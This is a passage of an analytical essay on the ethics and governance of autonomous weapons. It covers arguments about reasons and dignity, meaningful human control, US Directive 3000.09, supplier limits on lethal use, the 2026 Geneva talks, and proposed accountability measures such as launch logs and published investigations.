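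The other argument applies even to a machine that always attacks the right target. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think people who kill in war should do so for the right reasons, and a machine can't act for reasons at all. They imagine a racist who joins a just war to kill members of a group he hates, but shoots only lawful targets. Most people would be uneasy about sending him, and Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think we should be uneasy about sending the machine too. They accept, though, that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh this concern.

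A conscript who fires because a sergeant said so, without thinking about why, is a difficult case for those who hold that killing in war requires the right reasons. On their view, this conscript acts wrongly even in a just war and against a lawful target, and armies have been full of such conscripts. If obedience is good enough for the conscript, it is hard to see why we should require more of a machine.

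Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, concede that the argument "cuts both ways", because a machine can't kill for the wrong reasons either. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) concludes that, as far as reasons go, such machines are preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably but not certainly act for the right ones. But a machine serves the purposes of whoever sends it. If a commander sends a drone to kill the people of a village out of hatred, the drone's own lack of hatred doesn't help them.

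Skerker and colleagues answer the conscript case by requiring only that soldiers be able to act for moral reasons, whether or not they do. They start from Walzer's view that soldiers on both sides have an equal right to kill. In their account, soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only with respect to enemies who can understand the value of a human life. They compare this to a client who lets her accountant see her financial documents without giving him the right to send them to another firm.

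An officer who launches a missile from a submarine meets their condition because the officer selects the target and can understand what it means to kill the people there, even without ever seeing them. It doesn't matter that the missile has no reasons, because it doesn't choose anything.

The comparison with the accountant is open to question, because a client might happily let the other firm see her documents if it made fewer mistakes. The soldiers' consent is hypothetical, and Skerker and colleagues base it partly on what benefits soldiers on both sides. A soldier might well prefer to face a machine that reliably recognises surrender than a frightened nineteen-year-old with a rifle. Even if nobody can give a machine permission to kill, as Skerker and colleagues would reply, the soldier could still permit the enemy commander to use one.

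They also accept that a weapon too simple to follow the moral rules of war is only a tool a person uses to kill. Their objection covers much more capable machines, which could follow those rules without understanding why they matter. It therefore doesn't seem to apply to the drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia.

### Dignity and the distant killer

The South African lawyer Christof Heyns, who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations from 2010 to 2016, argued that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. In his view, the machine treats its victim as data, no one considers whether this particular person should die, and the victim can't appeal to anybody's humanity. The ICRC (2022) likewise argues for ruling out autonomous weapons that target people, both "to safeguard humanity" and to protect civilians and wounded soldiers.

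But a shell can't recognise a human being either. Artillery crews often fire at a point on a map, and the bomber crews over Dresden could not make out the people in the streets. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, much of the killing in modern war violates it. If it requires only that someone recognise that people will die and take responsibility for killing them, a commander who launches a drone can meet the requirement.

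Sparrow begins with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that even in war, whatever we do to an enemy must be compatible with treating them as a person. But a missile officer seldom knows whom a cruise missile will kill, and nobody can know in advance who will step on a mine, so Sparrow concedes that a commander's ignorance of the victim's identity can't be what makes an autonomous weapon disrespectful.

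Sparrow bases his argument against autonomous weapons on what using them expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse is a war crime, even though the dead don't suffer, because people understand it as contempt. Sparrow cites a survey showing strong public hostility to robots that kill, and infers that using them expresses a similar contempt. That hostility may not be very firm. In a 2016 study, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans were more willing to accept autonomous weapons if the weapons would protect American troops. Sparrow himself accepts that ideas of respectful treatment can change.

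Heyns's argument is more convincing when the machine replaces someone who would have seen the victim. Some Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones by raising their hands to the camera, which worked because a pilot was watching. An autonomous drone would take away that chance to surrender unless it could recognise what they were doing. If the same drone replaced an artillery shell, the soldiers would lose no such chance, because they could not have surrendered to the shell either.

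In November 2026, a conference in Geneva failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2026). On 3 December, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, on the principle stated in its title. That principle seems to require a wider ban, because a drone that selects a tank also kills the crew, through the same kind of process that would kill a soldier on foot.

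A ban limited to anti-personnel weapons is easier to defend by pointing to their likely effects, because people can stop being lawful targets much faster than tanks can. The ICRC's working paper adds that armed groups and criminals could acquire weapons that hunt people. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) argues that the people who suffer most from such weapons will be those with the fewest means of making their own or defending themselves.

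### What better machines would change

Better sensors and training could resolve the objections about mistakes, and perhaps most of those about practical judgement. They would also strengthen Arkin's case. The argument about reasons and Heyns's argument about dignity would still apply however accurate machines became, though neither clearly distinguishes a machine from an unthinking conscript or an artillery shell. Both arguments would be much weaker if a machine came to understand what it means to kill someone.

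A machine might refuse an order for moral reasons, as a soldier can. But if its owners could change its values whenever it refused, its refusals would not constrain them. The argument from refusal therefore depends less on how good the machines are than on who can change their values.

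## Which rules would keep a human answerable?

If a machine's owners can change its values whenever it refuses an order, rules have to bind the owners. Governments and philosophers have proposed several standards for how closely people must direct a weapon that selects its own targets. They sound alike but differ in who must know what about the weapon, and when.

### Tracking and tracing

Campaigners began calling for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons around 2013, but the phrase had no agreed definition. In a 2018 paper, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for it, tracking and tracing. They adapted both from a theory by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people control their own actions.

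Tracking means that the weapon's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. If children run up to a gun truck that a drone is about to attack, the drone's users have a strong reason not to attack, so the drone should break off. Having a person at the controls does not guarantee this, because an operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on adds nothing to the system's response to reasons. A drone without a pilot could in principle meet the condition, provided it held fire whenever its users had good reason not to attack.

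Tracing requires at least one person involved in the weapon's design or use to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. That person need not be watching when it attacks. A drunk driver may likewise have no real control of the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink before driving.

A weapon can fail the tracking condition and still come close to meeting the tracing condition. If Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of the test near Bakhmut is accurate, the drones failed tracking because a soldier raising his hands would not have changed what they did. But the people who launched them knew that everything in the area would die, which is much of what tracing requires.

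The theory has gaps. A drone that helps a commander massacre villagers out of hatred responds perfectly to that commander's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that hatred is not a relevant moral reason, but they then need a separate account of which reasons are relevant. The tracing condition is also rather easy to satisfy if one knowledgeable person is enough, because that person could be an engineer with no power to stop the launch. A stricter version would require the officer who authorises the launch to have that knowledge.

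### Judgement instead of control

The United States prefers the phrase in its own directive, "appropriate levels of human judgment". At talks in Geneva in March 2026, its diplomats rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026).

They argue that the law of war already requires human judgement in applying distinction, proportionality and precautions, so a new standard is unnecessary. They also think no single threshold suits every weapon, since a system defending a base against drones may need less human input than a loitering munition in a city. A fixed standard might also handicap armies that obeyed it against enemies that did not. This last concern affects the Pentagon's purchases as well as its position in Geneva. The Congressional Research Service notes that some American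 defence leaders think the country may have to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

More than 70 states supported a binding standard of control at the March session. Austria later warned that letting each government set its own standard would produce a "myriad of national approaches" that could undermine the law. That fear is reasonable, because a government could then decide that very little human judgement is appropriate.

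"Meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate", though, and the American objection about flexibility has some force against a rule that someone must steer every weapon. The Lieber Institute imagines a destroyer's crew in the Red Sea having to stay in manual mode while fast threats approach. But tracking and tracing would not require manual mode, so the objection doesn't apply to meaningful human control defined that way.

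An officer who honestly believes a false report acts in good faith, so "good faith" alone would excuse most of the mistakes behind the deaths at Kunduz and Kabul. Requiring "care" as well would add little if it meant only that the officer tried, since almost everyone would pass. If it meant the care a competent officer would take, an officer who never asked how old the footage was would fail the test.

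### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The 2023 directive demands more than its best-known phrase suggests. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the forces field them. Among other things, they check that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, or will break off or ask an operator for instructions if it can't. If engineers substantially change the algorithms, the targets or the intended surroundings, the weapon needs a new review.

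The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this senior review, along with some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles. The directive does not apply to mines. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

In 2026 a department official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon contradicts this. The official added that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. That is right, but a chain of command includes many people, and the statement doesn't help a bereaved family find out which of them to ask.

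The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would put the directive's review process into law. Liang reports that the bill would also require human supervision, a way to stop an attack, and records of the data and logic behind each target selection. An unlinked drone like those near Bakhmut would seem to fail the first two requirements. But the committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

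| Standard | Who must know | What they must know | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking and tracing | At least one person who designs or uses the weapon | What it can do, and that others may hold them responsible | Before or during the attack |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior reviewers and trained operators | Test results, risks to non-targets, the weapon's limits | Before development, before fielding and in use |
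| "Good faith human judgement and care" | The commander or operator | Whatever reasonable care would have revealed, on the stricter reading | When they decide |
| Senate draft | Operators, and later investigators | What the weapon is doing, and why it selected the target | During and after the attack |

Suppose a test engineer knows that a drone mistakes irrigation pipes for gun barrels, but the commander who sends it over farmland does not. The commander acts in good faith, and has taken care if he asked about known faults and nobody told him. Tracing is doubtful, because neither of them knows about both the fault and the farmland. Under the directive, the reviewers should have seen the test results and the operators' training should have covered the weapon's limits, so an investigator can look for where the warning got lost. The Senate's records would show that the software had mistaken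 a pipe for a gun.

### The revision that has not appeared

President Trump's order of 5 June 2026 set a 3 September deadline for the revised directive. The department had not published a new text by late September, according to LB.ua's summary of a *Washington Post* report, and the 2023 version still seems to be the only public one.

The order could make the revised directive either looser or stricter. It requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that has no radio link. If the Pentagon applied the definition literally to each weapon in flight, the new directive would be stricter than the old one, though the administration probably doesn't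 intend this.

In a letter to Pete Hegseth a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that shorter testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to reducing civilian harm. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS he was less worried, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. That trust seems better founded for friendly fire than for civilian harm, since an army quickly notices when a weapon hits its own troops. The Senate committee wants the Pentagon's independent testing office to check these weapons, but the office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

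The directive does not cover software that only recommends targets, so a revision of that kind would not have applied to the choice of the school at Minab. The revised targeting doctrine provides most of the checks on such recommendations, and it already calls for current data. Stronger wording would achieve little unless someone had to record, for each target, when they last looked at it.

Responsibility for autonomous weapons may soon move to an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to choose its commander by 7 January 2027 and have it partly working by 1 October. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

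Putting a single four-star officer in charge of drones could make it easier to find out who accepted a known fault. But the mission statement Vincent quotes is about building cheap unmanned systems quickly. If the officer's command buys the drones and other commanders launch them, each may assume the other has checked how the software performs over farmland.

### May a supplier limit lethal use?

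Early in 2026 the AI company Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but the Pentagon insisted on access for "any lawful use". The Lieber Institute reports that the Pentagon then reached an agreement with OpenAI that referred to existing policy on human control.

A supplier often knows better than its customer where a product fails, and its refusal to sell the product for a task it can't do safely is one more check on a bad decision. But voters can't remove a company's executives, and soldiers need to know that their software will work tomorrow. The concern about reliability is strongest when a supplier could switch a system off in the middle of an operation, and much weaker when the supplier only states before signing a contract what the product is not for.

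Trump's June order treats both as problems. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially alter it without the government's approval. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. A company may still decline to sell, but it risks losing its other government work if officials decide that its conditions amount to repeatedly acting against those policies.

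A ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have covered the best-known military use of Anthropic's model. According to the *Washington Post* report, American forces used it to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of the war on Iran. If people approved those targets, the weapons were not fully autonomous. A rule requiring suppliers to disclose the faults they know about may matter more for accountability. A government that demands every lawful use takes on the job of deciding which uses are safe, and it can't do that well without the test results.

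### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterised these weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. The following week, their Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told diplomats that the report covered control and human judgement, ways to reduce risk, and accountability, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Italy's delegate said that people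 could exercise human control "directly or indirectly". Under that wording, a commander who sets the area and time limit before launch might count as exercising it.

The text lost several safeguards in the final session. In about 15 hours of closed talks, American and Russian delegates secured the removal of requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, LB.ua reports. They also had a reference to ethical considerations removed. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) adds that the deletions included a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Such a review does little if the reviewer has 20 seconds and tends to trust the machine, but the clause would have given someone a duty that an investigator could later ask about.

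Austria, Switzerland and South Africa wanted to negotiate next. France was willing to negotiate but would accept less. Russia saw no need for new restrictions and thought each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States asked for several more years of expert work, including on when states should review a modified weapon. Its own directive already sets a rule on this for American forces, so it presumably could have supported a similar rule for everyone.

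By August more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. During the review conference in November, the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. JURIST names Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as leading the push for a binding protocol.

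Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that most states at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. The experts will instead "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide later whether it should be binding.

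The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The change of verb probably matters less than it seems, because Russia or the United States could also have blocked a treaty at the end of formal negotiations. The loss of the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" matters more, since the experts now have no agreed starting point for what the instrument should forbid.

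States that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. It would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, and its members might leave in a crisis. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the mine treaty because they feared Russia.

### Measures that would help an investigator

An army can adopt most of the useful measures without waiting for a treaty. Each deals with a particular failure, so it helps to ask where a decision is likely to go wrong.

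Limits on area, time and target type help a commander predict what the weapon will meet. If an air force cuts a drone's search from six square kilometres for four hours to one square kilometre for half an hour, and traffic is evenly spread, civilian trucks face one forty-eighth of the exposure. A short time limit also makes it more likely that the commander's information about the area is still true when the drone attacks. The American directive requires a weapon to stay within the limits its commander intends, but it doesn't stop the commander from choosing wide ones, so somebody more senior has to set a maximum.

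Requiring one named officer to authorise each launch addresses the problem of many hands. The officer would sign beforehand for the target category, the area, the expected error rate there and the age of the information. The analyst and the engineer would still answer for their own work, but the family would know whom to ask first. This could make the officer a scapegoat, so the signed form should also name whoever set the number of launches, and the officer must be able to refuse to sign without penalty.

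Logs can preserve evidence that would otherwise be lost when the drone explodes. The army can keep a copy of the exact software and mission file at its base, and investigators can later run that software on images of the place to see whether it mistakes a pipe for a gun. To let them check that nobody has changed the copy, the army could give an outside body a hash before the launch. A hash is a short code computed from the files, and altered files would produce a different code. The hash would not reveal anything about the mission, but a government could still refuse to hand over the files.

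Shared incident reports would help forces learn from earlier mistakes. If a fault appears once in 200 launches, a unit that makes 20 launches has about a one in ten chance of seeing it, while a force that makes 2,000 will see it about ten times. The Senate draft would create a repository for failures and near misses. If the reports reach the people who launch the drones, a commander would have little excuse for not knowing about a recorded fault.

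Governments should publish investigations by a fixed deadline, because a repository inside the Pentagon does not inform the public. A deadline would address delays like the one after Minab, where officials have withheld the findings for months. Governments have real secrets to protect, but they can usually publish what they hit, how old the intelligence was and which check failed without revealing how they collected the intelligence. An independent body should decide on any longer delay, because the officials who want one may be the people the report criticises.

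Compensation can address harm that occurs even when everyone takes care. If governments had to pay without proof of fault, as in Rebecca Crootof's proposal for war torts, relatives wouldn't have to search for evidence they can't obtain. They still wouldn't know why the drone attacked the truck, so a government that pays should also have to explain what happened.
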